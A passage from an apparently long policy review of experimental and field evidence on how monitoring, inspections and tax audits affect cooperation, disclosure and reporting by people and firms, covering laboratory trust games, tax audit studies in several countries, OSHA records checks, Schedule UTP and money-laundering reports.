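where θ measures how easily he feels guilty. Each extra point costs him 1 and spares him 2θ of guilt, so an agent whose θ is above one-half gives exactly what he thinks she expects. Control lowers his transfer only if it lowers his estimate of her expectations. An agent who would have given 30 may take a minimum of 10 to mean that 10 is all she hopes for.

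Audits can reduce disclosure even when nobody feels insulted by them. Staff at a plant could take a form with 12 boxes as a complete list of what the regulator wants to know, and stop mentioning anything else. A regulator could avoid this fairly easily by asking what the form leaves out.

Both variations are encouraging for ordinary inspections. A programme that visits every plant in an industry doesn't single any of them out, and a pollution inspection resembles the game in which the minimum prevented theft, because it is meant to stop the plant from harming its neighbours. When a regulator audits one firm an extra time and won't say why, it does single that firm out, and the audit may not seem meant to prevent harm to others.

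### Whether the effect needs a close relationship

Some economists have argued that control reduces the willingness to cooperate mainly between people who are close. Paying a child to help around the house may weaken a goodwill that a company and its supplier never had. If these economists are right, regulators have little to worry about, because firms rarely feel close to them.

Masella and colleagues tested this by dividing participants into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Members of each group discussed a quiz together and competed against the other group for a prize. Everyone then played the game once with a member of their own group and once with a member of the other. Agents were more generous to their own group, but control reduced transfers by about the same amount in both cases, from 6.1 to 4.9 points within groups and from 3.4 to 2.5 between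 them.

The totals were similar because two differences offset each other. The analysis covered only agents who gave more than the minimum when free, since only they could reduce their transfers in response to control. Of these, 57% expected a principal from the other group to control them, but only 21% expected it from their own. Agents who hadn't expected control reacted about twice as strongly as those who had. But when expectations were the same, control by an outsider provoked more hostility than control by an insider.

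| Agent's expectation | Average cut, principal from own group | Average cut, principal from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to be controlled | 0.43 points | 1.3 points |
| Did not expect it | 1.9 points | 2.6 points |

A routine inspection is most like the top right cell, where an outsider imposes control that the firm expected. The cut there is half the size of the cut in the cell below, so a surprise audit by an agency that used to leave the firm alone should do more damage. But people still react to control they expect. In the ordinary game at Mannheim, 28 of the 32 agents whom Schnedler and Vadovic asked had expected the principal to impose the minimum, and the hidden cost was still almost 7 points.

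David Dickinson and Marie-Claire Villeval created closeness more naturally, by letting principals and agents talk face to face for five minutes. Masella and colleagues report that monitoring was no more effective between people who had met than between strangers.

### Resentment or news about other people

Reciprocity is the most familiar explanation for these reactions. People return the treatment they get, so an agent who feels distrusted becomes less generous to the person who distrusts him. In 2007, Dirk Sliwka proposed a different explanation, in which agents infer from control how others behave. Many people will do their share as long as most others do. If a principal who has seen many agents decides that she needs to set a minimum, the agent may infer that most people shirk and see no reason to act differently.

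The explanations differ on what happens when a rule requires the regulator to check everyone. If the law requires a yearly inspection of every boiler, the inspector hasn't chosen to distrust anybody, so under the reciprocity account the owner has no reason to retaliate and should be about as open as before. Under the news account, the effect depends on how old the rule is. Owners learn nothing from a 30-year-old rule, but a new one, passed because the regulator believes that cheating is common, could persuade honest owners that their competitors have been cheating. They might then become less open even before an inspector visits them. An audit aimed at a single firm should provoke a strong reaction from that firm under the reciprocity account, but a weaker one under the news account, because the firm learns little from it about anyone else.

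The game with the computer program doesn't show which explanation is right. The agent has less reason to feel insulted, but he also learns less about the principal's opinion of people, since she may have imposed the minimum only because of the computer. The hostility towards outsiders fits reciprocity better, because a principal who prefers Kandinsky knows no more about how people behave than one who prefers Klee.

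Principals in laboratory games know very little about other agents, so the games may understate the importance of what a decision to check reveals about others. A regulator who has inspected hundreds of firms knows how many of them cheat, and firms are aware of this.

### Monitoring people at work

There is less evidence from real jobs, and it is more divided. In *Monitoring Motivation and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues tested the "rational cheater model", in which employees shirk whenever the benefit exceeds the expected cost. Firms in Kaplow and Shavell's theory make the same calculation. When monitoring became less strict, most workers performed worse, as the model predicts. In *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, Landry, Lange and colleagues used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little support for hidden costs of rewards and punishments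 outside the laboratory.

Resentment may be easier to see in parts of a job that nobody is checking. Belot and Schröder, in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, hired students to identify euro coins, and in some cases monitored the work and penalised mistakes. Accuracy improved only when the penalties were harsh, but students became substantially less punctual under both harsh and mild penalties. Because those facing mild penalties became less punctual without becoming more accurate, withdrawn goodwill seems a better explanation than effort moving from one part of the job to another. That explanation has limits, though, because about 10% of the students stole whether or not they were monitored.

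In the most recent of the field experiments, *Adverse effects of control?*, Herz and Zihlmann (2024) hired 693 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. The workers didn't know they were part of a study. Each received a dollar for extracting information from 20 photographs of lacrosse matches, and could skip any photograph by declaring it unreadable. The researchers then offered a second batch on the same terms, but told a randomly chosen group that anyone who declared more than 8 of the 20 photographs unreadable would not be paid.

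The researchers made this control as ineffective as they could. Anyone who wanted to shirk could call a photograph readable and type in nonsense. Because the control did little to prevent shirking, any hidden cost should show up as a fall in output. Output fell by 5.5%. The loss came from the more motivated workers, those who had spent more time than most on the first batch, when nobody was checking. Their output fell by 8.7%, while that of the less motivated workers didn't fall at all. Workers also got 20.5% fewer of the hardest third of photographs right, but did as well as before on the easiest third.

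This pattern is bad for regulators, because the people who volunteer information are likely to be the motivated ones, and working out what an inspector has failed to ask is one of the harder parts of cooperating. Resentment may have caused it, but so may lowered expectations, as in Schnedler and Vadovic's model. Only two photographs in each batch were truly unreadable, so a limit of eight may have led workers to think the employer would be satisfied with much less than they had been doing.

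Unlike these studies, the laboratory experiment *Spillover Effects of Monitoring* measured whether people told the truth. Participants reported their own winnings from two tasks at once. The experimenters never penalised lies about one task. For the other, they varied whether they could see the true result and whether they punished false reports. As monitoring of that task increased, participants lied less about it and significantly more about the unpenalised task.

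This result is much closer to disclosure than a transfer of points is, but it also has two possible explanations. Participants may have felt less obliged to be honest with someone who was checking up on them. Or they may have wanted a certain amount of money, and taken more through one report to replace what they could no longer take through the other. A firm could do the same regardless of how it felt about its regulator. The participants also had to report something, so the experiment tested whether they would lie when asked, whereas a firm that isn't candid usually says nothing.

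### From students to companies

A company should be less sensitive to being checked than a student given 120 points in a game. Its lawyers, who are paid to think about penalties, review a formal report of a violation before it goes out. Its shareholders gain nothing if a director refuses to cooperate out of hurt pride. It will also deal with the same regulator for decades, so an uncooperative response may later lose it a permit or make the regulator less patient, whereas an agent in the game never meets the principal again. These differences suggest that crowding out has little effect on the kind of disclosures the EPA counts.

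But before lawyers can review a disclosure, someone has to raise the problem, as the worker at Boeing's 787 plant did. Many people between the factory floor and the legal department can decide that something isn't worth mentioning, and most of them neither bear the penalty nor receive the discount. Their motives are closer to those of the participants in these experiments, and they can hold back without anyone noticing. A company could therefore keep filing its self-reports on schedule while its engineers gradually stopped talking to inspectors.

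The minimum in the game also differs from an inspection because it is always enforced and the principal chooses to impose it, whereas inspectors miss things and often visit a plant because the law requires it. A duty to report certain facts is closer to the minimum, since it sets a floor that firms can stop at. The experiments may therefore apply better to reporting rules than to inspections, where the inspector's behavior has a separate effect.

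The biggest gap in this evidence is that no agent was controlled by the same principal year after year. These games measure the reaction to a single act of control, and even the Mechanical Turk experiment introduced control only once. The importance of expectations suggests that the harm per visit should shrink as visits become routine. Staff who have seen an inspector every spring for ten years learn nothing about his opinion of them from the eleventh visit, though they could learn a good deal from an extra, unexplained autumn visit to their plant alone.

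## What taxpayers and firms report after an audit

Most taxpayers deal with the same authority for decades, and many file a return every year whether or not they have been audited. Researchers can therefore compare how a taxpayer's reporting changed after an audit with how it changed over the same years among similar taxpayers who were not audited. This is why the effect of audits on reporting is best measured in tax.

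Tax returns are mandatory, so they can't show whether people volunteer more information after an audit. They also record the income people report, not their true income. Comparing audited taxpayers with unaudited ones shows whether audits raise reported income on average, but not how much income the audited taxpayers still hide. To measure that, the tax authority would have to audit them again. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) examines a British programme that randomly selected more than 53,000 tax returns for audit, but the authority had audited far too few people a second time for the researchers to measure how honest they had become.

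### What a taxpayer might learn from an audit

In Allingham and Sandmo's basic economic model of tax evasion (1972), an audit has no effect on later reports. The taxpayer already knows the chance of an audit and the size of the penalty, so he learns nothing from being audited. Real taxpayers are less sure of both and may react to an audit in several ways.

The usual explanation for specific deterrence is that an audited taxpayer concludes that audits are more common than he thought. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) shows why this can be reasonable. In its model, a regulator pays a start-up cost before it can inspect, for example to hire specialists, and only a running cost after that. Suppose an inspection costs $10,000, starting up costs another $20,000, and catching an offender is worth $100,000 to the regulator. Looking only at the current period, an idle regulator gains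 by starting if more than 30% of firms are offending, but an active one gains by continuing if more than 10% are. Firms that hear of a conviction infer that the regulator has already paid to start, so they expect more inspections and offend less. If the regulator then catches nobody for a while, firms gradually come to believe it has stopped, and offending returns to its old level. The model describes firms that learn of somebody else's conviction, but an audited taxpayer could reason the same way.

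An audited taxpayer could also conclude that he is now less likely to be audited. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers in the First World War who preferred to hide in bomb craters because they thought a second bomb was unlikely to land in the same place. The belief is mistaken if the authority picks taxpayers at random. But an office with few staff might well choose someone else the following year, in which case the belief would be correct.

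Other reactions have little to do with the chance of another audit. A taxpayer who has just paid a large bill may try to recover the money by hiding more income. He may resent the audit and feel less obliged to be honest, like the control-averse participants in the laboratory games. Or he may learn how little the auditor can see. A café owner learns that hiding cash sales is fairly safe if her auditor spends two days on her car expenses and never checks the till. But the auditor also learns about the taxpayer. Once the tax office knows that a landlord collects £9,000 a year in rent, he will find it hard to declare £5,000 next time.

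Much of the support for the bomb-crater effect comes from laboratory experiments, in which students reported less income immediately after an audit. Advani and his colleagues mention another experiment with real taxpayers that found no such drop. In *Does Whistleblowing on Tax Evaders Reduce Ingroup Cooperation?*, the effect appeared only when participants couldn't inform on each other. When they could, an audit in one round led to more honest reports in the next, presumably because it suggested that someone had informed. Kasper and Rablen (2023) point out that if the experimental results held for real taxpayers, authorities should carry out as few audits as possible while making people believe that audits are likely.

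### Audits in person and by post

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used to conduct most audits of individuals face to face. By 2023 it was conducting about 85% of them by post, at an average cost of $564 each, compared with $6,418 for one in person. In *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) tested whether postal audits work as well as in-person ones.

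The researchers used the records of about 380,000 self-employed Americans. For the 2014 tax year, the IRS audited over 3,000 of them in person and almost 14,000 by post. The IRS chose these people because their returns looked risky, so the researchers reweighted the unaudited group to resemble the audited ones on more than 200 variables, including the IRS's own risk score. They then compared how reported tax changed in each group.

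The timing of an audit mattered. In an early audit, the IRS contacted the taxpayer before he had filed his next return. In a late one, he had already filed that return but not the one after it.

| Type of audit | Change in reported tax compared with unaudited taxpayers |
|---|---|
| Early, in person | Up 42% ($2,500) on average over two years |
| Late, in person | Up 21% ($1,600) |
| Early, by post | Down 3% ($71) in the first year and 6% ($127) in the second |
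| Late, by post | Up 26% ($1,294) in the first year after the audit |

Audits of returns for 2010 to 2013 produced similar results. In-person audits therefore seem to have consistently increased reporting, while early postal audits reduced it slightly. About half of postal audits are early, so this small reduction affects many people.

None of the usual explanations accounts for this well. If a letter teaches people that the IRS can't see much, a late letter should teach them the same thing. A late letter should also cause resentment, and in a survey most people whom the IRS had audited by post said that it hadn't audited them. Beer and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that early and late letters had different effects because they asked about different tax issues. The drop came mainly from people who reported no taxable income and from those in the top quarter, who earned more than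 $70,000. The researchers suspect a psychological cause but don't know what it is.

Surprisingly for anyone worried about burdensome oversight, the only type of audit here that backfired was a cheap one that many recipients barely noticed. The expensive and intrusive audits had the most reliable positive effect.

### Who changes their reports

The British programme chose taxpayers at random, so its results reflect underpayment among taxpayers generally. Of the people audited, 36% had paid too little tax, by an average of £2,314. The average across all audits, including those that found nothing, was £826.

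*The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, a working paper by Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), tracks what people reported in the years after a random audit. The tax authority doesn't tell taxpayers whether it picked them at random or because it suspected them, so their reactions to random audits should resemble those to ordinary ones. Reported tax rose, peaked two years after the audited year and stayed significantly higher for five years. Over those five years, an audited person paid an extra £1,230 on average, about one and a half times what the audit had uncovered. The paper found no sign of a bomb-crater effect, in which taxpayers report less after an audit because they think another is unlikely soon.

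They then used the pattern of the increase to work out its cause. If people had come to expect a bigger penalty, the increase should have been permanent. If they had come to expect more audits, it should have faded at the same rate for every kind of income. If the audit mattered because it had given the authority information, the increase should have lasted longest for steady kinds of income, since a figure from 2005 is a much better guide to someone's pension in 2009 than to the profits of a market stall that year.

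Pension income fitted the information explanation. Six years after its peak, the increase in reported pension income was still 80% of its highest level, whereas the increases in self-employment income and dividends had almost disappeared within three years. To check that this didn't just reflect differences between pensioners and self-employed people, Advani and colleagues looked at people with two kinds of income. The increase in the less steady kind fell back faster in eight of ten comparisons. Chance alone would produce at least eight 5.5% of the time, but that figure probably overstates the strength of the evidence, because the ten comparisons involve only five kinds of income and so aren't independent.

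Results from other countries are broadly similar. *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* summarises an American study in which random audits raised reported wages by 0.4% over three years and self-employment income by 7.5%. Employers report wages to the IRS separately, so employees had little room to underreport them. The same researchers, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, found in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (2018) that the increase was short-lived where no third party reported the income, and that people whose incomes varied a lot also soon went back to their old behaviour.

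If the information explanation is right, people report more after an audit mostly because they can no longer get away with hiding what the auditor has seen. They haven't necessarily become more open in general. A firm might start reporting accurately on a tank whose leaks an inspector has measured, but still volunteer nothing about its other tanks.

The British increase came only from people whose returns contained errors, whether or not they had paid a penalty. People whose returns were correct didn't change how they reported. Advani and his colleagues compared people who had already been audited with people who would later be audited with the same result. An earlier British study compared taxpayers whose returns were correct to a random group. That comparison is less reliable because the random group includes evaders, so the two groups could differ for reasons unrelated to the audit. *The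 Deterrence Effect of Real-World Operational Tax Audits*, which uses Italian records, reports that audits raised reported income lastingly, but not when the authority found no extra income to tax.

More worryingly, a 2020 study by the researchers who later compared postal and face-to-face audits found that self-employed taxpayers became less compliant after an audit detected no non-compliance. These taxpayers could include both honest people and evaders who fooled the auditor. The honest may have taken offence, the evaders may have learned that their method works, and cautious people may have discovered that they could claim more than they had. Any of these reactions would lower average reported tax.

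For a regulator that relies on disclosure, evaders whom an audit fails to catch matter at least as much as honest taxpayers who resent being audited. When an inspector misses a fault at a plant, the managers have reason to think the next inspector will miss it too, and so have less reason to report it. An audit too shallow to find the problem may therefore be worse than no audit, although the British and Italian studies suggest that this isn't the usual outcome.

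### How companies respond

Most of this evidence concerns individuals, but *Tax enforcement and firm performance* (Harju, Kotakorpi and colleagues, 2025) covers every firm in Finland. The Finnish tax authority chooses firms to audit by risk, and profit growth at the audited firms tended to slow in the year or two beforehand. Temporary slowdowns often reverse by themselves, so a simple comparison of profits before and after would attribute the recovery to the audit. The researchers therefore matched 19,425 audited firms with about 354,000 unaudited ones that had similar revenue, profits and recent growth. Profits in the two groups had moved almost in parallel for four years before the audits.

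Reported profits at the audited firms rose immediately after the audit and stayed higher throughout the five-year follow-up. The working-paper version, *How Do Firms Respond to Risk-based Tax Audits?* (Harju, Kotakorpi and colleagues, 2024), reports an average increase of 12.3%, or about €2,030 a year. Reported revenue rose by 4.5%, wage costs by 6.8% and the number of employees by 2.8%. Some firms seem to have been hiding both workers and sales, since a firm that only wanted to reduce its tax on profits would have exaggerated its wage bill. This saved them payroll tax and made them look smaller, perhaps to attract less attention from auditors.

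The increase in profits came largely from firms that the auditors had found to be breaking the rules. About 4.6% of the unaudited firms went bankrupt. An audit raised the likelihood of bankruptcy by 39%, and the entire increase was among the rule-breaking firms. The profit results were similar when the analysis included only firms that survived the whole period, which suggests that the increase was not just due to failing firms dropping out of the average.

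Studies of larger American companies disagree. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, found that corporations gradually became more aggressive in avoiding tax for a few years after an audit and then cut back sharply. This could happen if companies feel safe just after an audit but come to expect another as time passes, a corporate version of the bomb-crater effect. By contrast, Duke University's *Understanding Corporate Tax Audits* (2024) describes research by Ga-Young Choi and Alex Kim in which public companies avoided less tax for at least three years from the start of an audit.

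DeBacker and his colleagues used IRS data but, as Harju and colleagues imply, had no comparison group of unaudited firms. Choi and Kim had no official list of audits, so they used a language model to infer them from companies' annual reports, whose wording is mostly boilerplate. The Finnish study is better evidence on how an audit affects a small or medium-sized firm, but the disagreement about large firms remains.

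Audits in Pakistan had no visible effect on firms' later behaviour in either direction. In *A Bird in the Hand*, Best, Shah and Waseem studied random audits of firms that pay value added tax and found that almost a third were evading it. They found no sign in more than ten measures of later behaviour that the audits had deterred evasion. One possible reason is that Pakistan recovered only 22% of the unpaid tax its auditors detected, according to Best's abstract for the paper. However, British taxpayers changed their reports even when they paid no penalty, so poor collection may be only part of the explanation.

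### The claim that heavy auditing backfires

The main evidence that auditing helps up to a point and then does harm comes from a comparison of countries. Mendoza, Wielhouwer and Kirchler (2017), in *The backfiring effect of auditing on tax compliance*, used 381 yearly observations from 50 countries between 2003 and 2014. They measured auditing by the number of checks the tax authority made per 100 taxpayers, and evasion by a survey in which business executives rated how common it was in their country from 0 to 10. They controlled for tax rates, national income, trust in government and lasting differences between countries.

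Executives reported the least evasion at moderate levels of auditing and more at either extreme, which gives a U-shaped curve. In the main version of the analysis, the part of the curve that depends on auditing is

evasion = 0.059 × a + 0.053 × a²

where a is the natural logarithm of the audit level divided by its geometric mean (an average that gives less weight to a few very high values). The curve reaches its lowest point at

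a = −0.059 / (2 × 0.053) = −0.557

which corresponds to an audit level of about 57% of the geometric mean, since e to the power −0.557 is 0.57. Beyond that level, more auditing goes with more perceived evasion.

This turning point is surprisingly low. The arithmetic mean was 7.4 checks per 100 taxpayers, but a few countries with extreme values raise it. About 85% of the observations lie between 0.2 and 20, a range whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 2. If the geometric mean is close to 2, evasion starts to rise at just over one check a year per 100 taxpayers. For comparison, the IRS's audit rate ranged from 0.8% to 4.75% between the 1960s and the 1990s. Taken literally, the curve would mean that many ordinary tax authorities were already auditing too much.

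The turning point is also very uncertain. The coefficient of 0.059 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and its margin of error alone would allow a turning point anywhere from about 25% to 140% of the mean. In the other analyses Mendoza and colleagues ran to check their result, the turning point falls between 35% and 119% of the mean. The upward bend is more robust, but it is shallow. A country with ten times as many checks as one at the turning point would score only about 0.3 points higher on the 10-point scale of perceived evasion. By comparison, a one-point fall in trust in government goes with a rise of almost half a point.

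A more basic problem is that the survey asked executives about other people's evasion. Executives who keep hearing about audits may conclude that evasion is common, so more auditing could raise the score even if evasion stayed the same. Mendoza and his colleagues suggest that heavy auditing could make taxpayers think everyone cheats, and then cheat themselves. But if taxpayers draw that conclusion, the executives in the survey probably do too, so the rising part of the curve could reflect a change in opinion with no change in behaviour.

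Authorities might also audit more because evasion is rising. The researchers found that past evasion didn't predict the level of auditing, but they accept that they can't fully rule out such problems.

The data also don't show what kind of auditing backfires. A check could be a letter or a visit by a team of inspectors, and 20 checks could mean 20 taxpayers checked once or one taxpayer checked 20 times. The highest level in the data, 239 checks per 100 taxpayers, is very unlikely to consist mainly of field audits. Since early letters slightly reduced reported tax in the United States, part of the rise could come from countries that send many letters. Mendoza and his colleagues say they would have liked to separate single audits from repeated ones but didn't have the data. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether repeatedly auditing a firm makes it report less.

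### Firms that face an audit every year

Answering that question properly would require following the same firms through their second and third audits, and hardly any studies do this. The Finnish records included about 8,400 audits of 4,012 firms that were audited more than once, but Harju and her coauthors used only each firm's first audit and dropped the firm after its second audit. This suited their purpose because it kept the effects of different audits separate. Their matching also removed the largest firms, which the Finnish authority audits most often.

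The closest available evidence comes from an IRS programme for large and complex companies. A team of agents and specialists spent much of the year at each company's offices, and the company knew it would be audited every year. *Tax Reporting Behavior Under Audit Certainty* (Ayers, Seidman and Towery, 2019) uses confidential records of which companies were in the programme. An earlier summary, *Taxpayer Behavior Under Audit Certainty*, reports that the study identified 405 companies that first entered the programme between 2000 and 2011. The study compared them with similar companies outside the programme and with others that had been in it for at least four years.

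Entering the programme made no detectable difference to the tax companies paid. Newcomers paid at about the same rate as companies outside it and companies with years of annual audits behind them. The long-standing members should have paid more than the newcomers if constant auditing had steadily made companies more honest, and less if it had bred resentment or taught them what the auditors tended to miss.

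However, companies outside the programme were also audited. According to an estimate that Mendoza and his colleagues cite, the IRS audited 29% of American public companies in an average year between 1992 and 2008. The study therefore compared frequent audits with annual ones, and can't show what would happen to a company that had never been audited. The result fits the penalty model's prediction that extra inspections matter less once the risk of detection is high. Even an annual audit doesn't cover every transaction, so a company in the programme could still hope that the agents would overlook a particular deduction.

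A company that expects an audit may also treat its tax return as an opening offer. In 1995, Minnesota's tax department told a randomly chosen group of people that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. Those with high incomes reported significantly less tax than similar people who weren't warned. The researchers suggested that wealthy people expected to negotiate the final bill, so they started with a low figure. People with low or middle incomes, who are less likely to have an adviser to negotiate for them, didn't report less. The same reasoning could apply to large companies, which have tax departments to negotiate for them.

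After entering the IRS programme, companies did set aside more money in their accounts for tax they might later owe on the positions in their current returns. Ayers and colleagues think managers may have learned from the audits that they had been too optimistic about winning disputes, or that some companies had wrongly set aside less because they didn't expect an audit. Either way, managers now expected the IRS to collect more, but the companies didn't pay more when they filed. The IRS got the extra money through larger settlements, after its agents had found the disputed items themselves.

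## How firms adapt their records and reports to what auditors check

When the IRS audits a company every year, the company's tax department learns which deductions the agents question, which records they ask for and which they never open. Managers at any repeatedly audited firm can learn the same things about their auditors. They have limited time and money for compliance, so they tend to spend more on what auditors check and less on everything else. They can do this without resenting the audits or falsifying records, as some factories do for their customers' auditors.

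Adaptation does harm only if auditors leave something that matters unchecked. A firm's reports can then grow longer while the regulator learns less from them. Suppose a safety manager spends 100 hours a month on 20 hazards, five hours on each, and auditors always check the same five hazards. If she doubles her time on those five, she has 50 hours left for the other 15, or a little over three hours each. Her file on the five hazards gets thicker, but she becomes less likely to find faults in the other 15, and so less likely to disclose them.

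### Fish vendors who learned the inspectors' routine

If people learn from each visit, frequent visits should help them adapt sooner. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) tested this in Chile, which bans sales of the critically endangered South Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. Government agents visited some markets and penalised vendors who sold hake. The researchers randomly varied how often the agents came and how predictable their visits were. They also sent surveyors posing as shoppers to try to buy hake, to detect sales that vendors hid from the agents.

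Hake sales fell twice as much in markets with enforcement as in the control markets. But many vendors kept selling hake out of sight or passed it off as August's catch. Visits on a predictable schedule had relatively little effect. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also tried more frequent visits, hoping to stop vendors from moving their sales to other days or nearby markets, but this backfired because vendors learned the routine sooner and hid more fish. Infrequent, unpredictable visits greatly reduced sales, even counting the hidden fish. The timing of the vendors' evasive tactics fitted a model of learning.

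More inspections may not encourage disclosure if they teach managers what inspectors check. In the earlier example, inspectors visited 60% of plants each year and noticed a particular fault on half their visits, which gave them a 30% chance of finding it. Visiting every plant would raise that chance to 50% if nothing else changed. But if managers learned enough from the extra visits to cut the inspectors' success rate from a half to a quarter, the chance would fall to 25%, and firms would have less reason to disclose than before.

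The results may not carry over to factories, because a boiler is harder to hide than a fish and the ban lasts only a month. The trial also measured illegal sales, not disclosure. Still, it is rare evidence on the frequency of checks, because the number of visits was set at random and the researchers had their own count of violations. The government eventually expanded the consumer information campaign that the researchers had also tested. According to the 2019 version of the study, the campaign achieved two-thirds of the gains of the best monitoring scheme.

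### Officials who chose the process with fewer checks

Another Chilean study, *Can Audits Backfire?* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2019), examines how public officials bought goods after an audit by the Comptroller Agency, which is supposed to enforce the national purchasing rules. Officials can buy through an auction or directly from a supplier, and the rules favour auctions. The agency used a scoring system to decide which public bodies to audit, so the researchers could compare bodies just above and just below the cut-off, which should have been similar in other ways.

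After an audit, officials held fewer auctions and signed more direct contracts, the opposite of what the agency wanted. The drop was largest for auctions with more than three bidders, and the increase in direct contracts was in those that needed only one quote. Officials must give one of 21 justifications for a direct contract, and almost half of the increase came from contracts they justified as an "emergency", the justification most open to abuse. Existing suppliers won more of the work, and prices rose for the few products whose prices could be compared.

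These results surprised the agency, which agreed to run extra audits to find the cause. Its auditors normally recorded only the infractions they found, but this time they recorded every check. Auctions went through more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts and produced twice as many infractions. Most of the difference arose at the award stage, which involves many more steps in an auction.

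Suppose an official has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step of a process. His chance of at least one infraction is 18% if the process has 10 steps and 33% if it has 20. An auction has more steps, so he looks worse when he holds one, even though he is just as careful. According to a 2023 version of the study, officials think the consequences of an infraction are severe, so they have good reason to prefer the shorter process.

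The researchers also found evidence against a version of the bomb-crater effect, in which officials cut corners because they don't expect another audit soon. The chance of an audit was, if anything, slightly higher in the year after one. Auditors also usually looked back several years, to the date of the previous audit, so waiting for a year without an audit would not have protected anyone.

Gerardino and colleagues studied public officials choosing how to buy things, but firms face a similar choice about their records. Suppose one firm logs every near miss and its competitor logs none. If inspectors check the logs for errors, the careful firm will get more citations. Gerardino and colleagues argue that audits will discourage any process with a longer paper trail unless the penalties for infractions in that process are lower. A regulator that wants firms to keep detailed records could therefore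 treat mistakes in those records leniently.

### Records that trigger an inspection

Firms have a stronger reason to change what they report when the report can trigger an inspection. In late 1981, workplace safety inspectors from the federal government and several states began checking factories' own injury records to decide which plants to inspect. Critics said this gave factories a reason to record fewer injuries.

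In *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries*, Ruser and Smith (1988) compared how reported injury rates changed after 1981 in states and industries with and without the records-check procedure. (OSHA is the federal workplace safety agency.) They used data on 3,059 plants that had not been inspected. They estimated that reported injury rates fell by 5% to 14%, other things being equal, at plants where inspectors might use the procedure.

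Some plants may have lowered their recorded injuries by becoming safer. *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, an analysis of 6,842 large plants between 1979 and 1985, found that injuries fell by 22% in the few years after an inspection that led to a penalty, but that inspections without a penalty had no apparent effect. It would be slightly odd if the possibility of a records check made plants much safer when an inspection without a penalty did not. Under-recording therefore probably explains at least part of the drop that Ruser and Smith found, although reported rates alone can't confirm this.

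Large companies faced a similar incentive in 2010, when the IRS introduced Schedule UTP, a form for reporting uncertain tax positions. American companies have to set aside a reserve in their published accounts for tax positions that the authorities might reject. They publish a combined figure for all countries, so the IRS can't tell from it which American deductions are doubtful. To identify them, the IRS requires companies to describe on Schedule UTP each federal tax position for which they have recorded a reserve. A company that records no reserve for a position doesn't have to list it unless it expects to go to court over it.

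Towery (2017), in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting*, used confidential tax returns to test whether companies stopped claiming doubtful deductions or only stopped recording reserves for them. The companies recorded smaller reserves but claimed no fewer tax benefits. Towery explains in a summary of the study, *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures of Tax Uncertainty*, that reserves fell more at companies under continual audit. These companies had the most to lose by disclosing a doubtful position, because the IRS had already assigned agents to examine their returns.

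Companies began to understate their doubts when recording a doubt meant having to describe it to the auditor. Frequent audits alone don't seem to have had this effect, since the companies in the previous section set aside more for disputed tax after annual audits began.

Wu (2022) interprets the change more favourably, arguing that companies had been setting aside too much and that their reserves became more accurate after the form appeared. Some of the drop could therefore be a correction, but it is hard to tell how much. *Does Schedule UTP Have Uniform Long-Run Effects on Corporate Tax Planning?*, which covers 2008 to 2013, also found that companies reported smaller uncertain benefits while paying tax at about the same rate. The form gave the IRS little information. According to Strategic Finance's *Reactions to Schedule UTP*, about half of the companies that filed it listed a single position,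 and the others listed two on average.

### When firms report too much

Firms can also protect themselves by reporting more than the regulator can use. American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect money laundering. The government introduced these reports in 1996 because launderers had learned to avoid an older rule that required banks to report every cash transaction above $10,000. The government deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that launderers would have no fixed rule to avoid, but this also left banks unsure what to report. Regulators fined banks for failing to report laundering but not for reporting innocent customers.

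Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, shows how this can make reports less informative. Suppose 100 of a bank's 10,000 transactions are laundering, and its staff judge 90% of transactions correctly. They will find 1,080 transactions suspicious, of which 90 are laundering and 990 are innocent. The other 8,920 look clean, but 10 of them are laundering. Filing a report costs the bank $20. If unreported laundering has a 5% chance of coming to light and the fine is $100,000, staying silent about a clean-looking transaction costs the bank, on average,

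10/8,920 × 5% × $100,000 = $5.61

Staying silent about a clean-looking transaction costs the bank less than filing a report, so it doesn't file one. Staying silent about a suspicious transaction would cost $417 on average, so the bank reports suspicious transactions. But if the fine rises to $1 million, silence about a clean-looking transaction costs $56, and the bank does better to report everything. The table shows what happens if investigators have time to look into 500 reports and always discover the truth.

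| | Bank reports suspicious transactions | Bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,080 | 10,000 |
| Share that are laundering | 8.3% | 1% |
| Laundering found in 500 investigations | About 42 cases | 5 cases |

When a bank reports every transaction, its reports don't help investigators decide which ones to examine. The bank has met its legal duty, but it hasn't passed on its staff's judgement about which transactions look suspicious, which was the most useful information it had.

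Closer scrutiny can have the same effect as a bigger fine. If the fine stays at $100,000 but the chance that unreported laundering is discovered rises from 5% to 20%, the expected fine for not reporting a clean-looking transaction is about $22. That is more than the $20 cost of a report, so the bank again reports everything. Takáts therefore recommends lower fines or a fee for each report. With a $1 million fine, a $40 fee would raise the cost of a report to $60, and the bank would again report only suspicious transactions.

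The American figures fit this theory. An earlier version of the paper (Takáts 2006) calculates that the annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 the agency that collects the reports worried that banks were filing them whether or not they suspected anything. However, prosecutions can fall for other reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities, and Takáts describes the evidence as scattered. The number of reports has kept growing, from about 840,000 in 2014 to more than 1.1 million in 2019 (Gao 2022).

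Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that in most countries banks and other private bodies filed more reports of lower quality, but in the Netherlands they filed fewer, better reports. They attribute the difference partly to legal culture.

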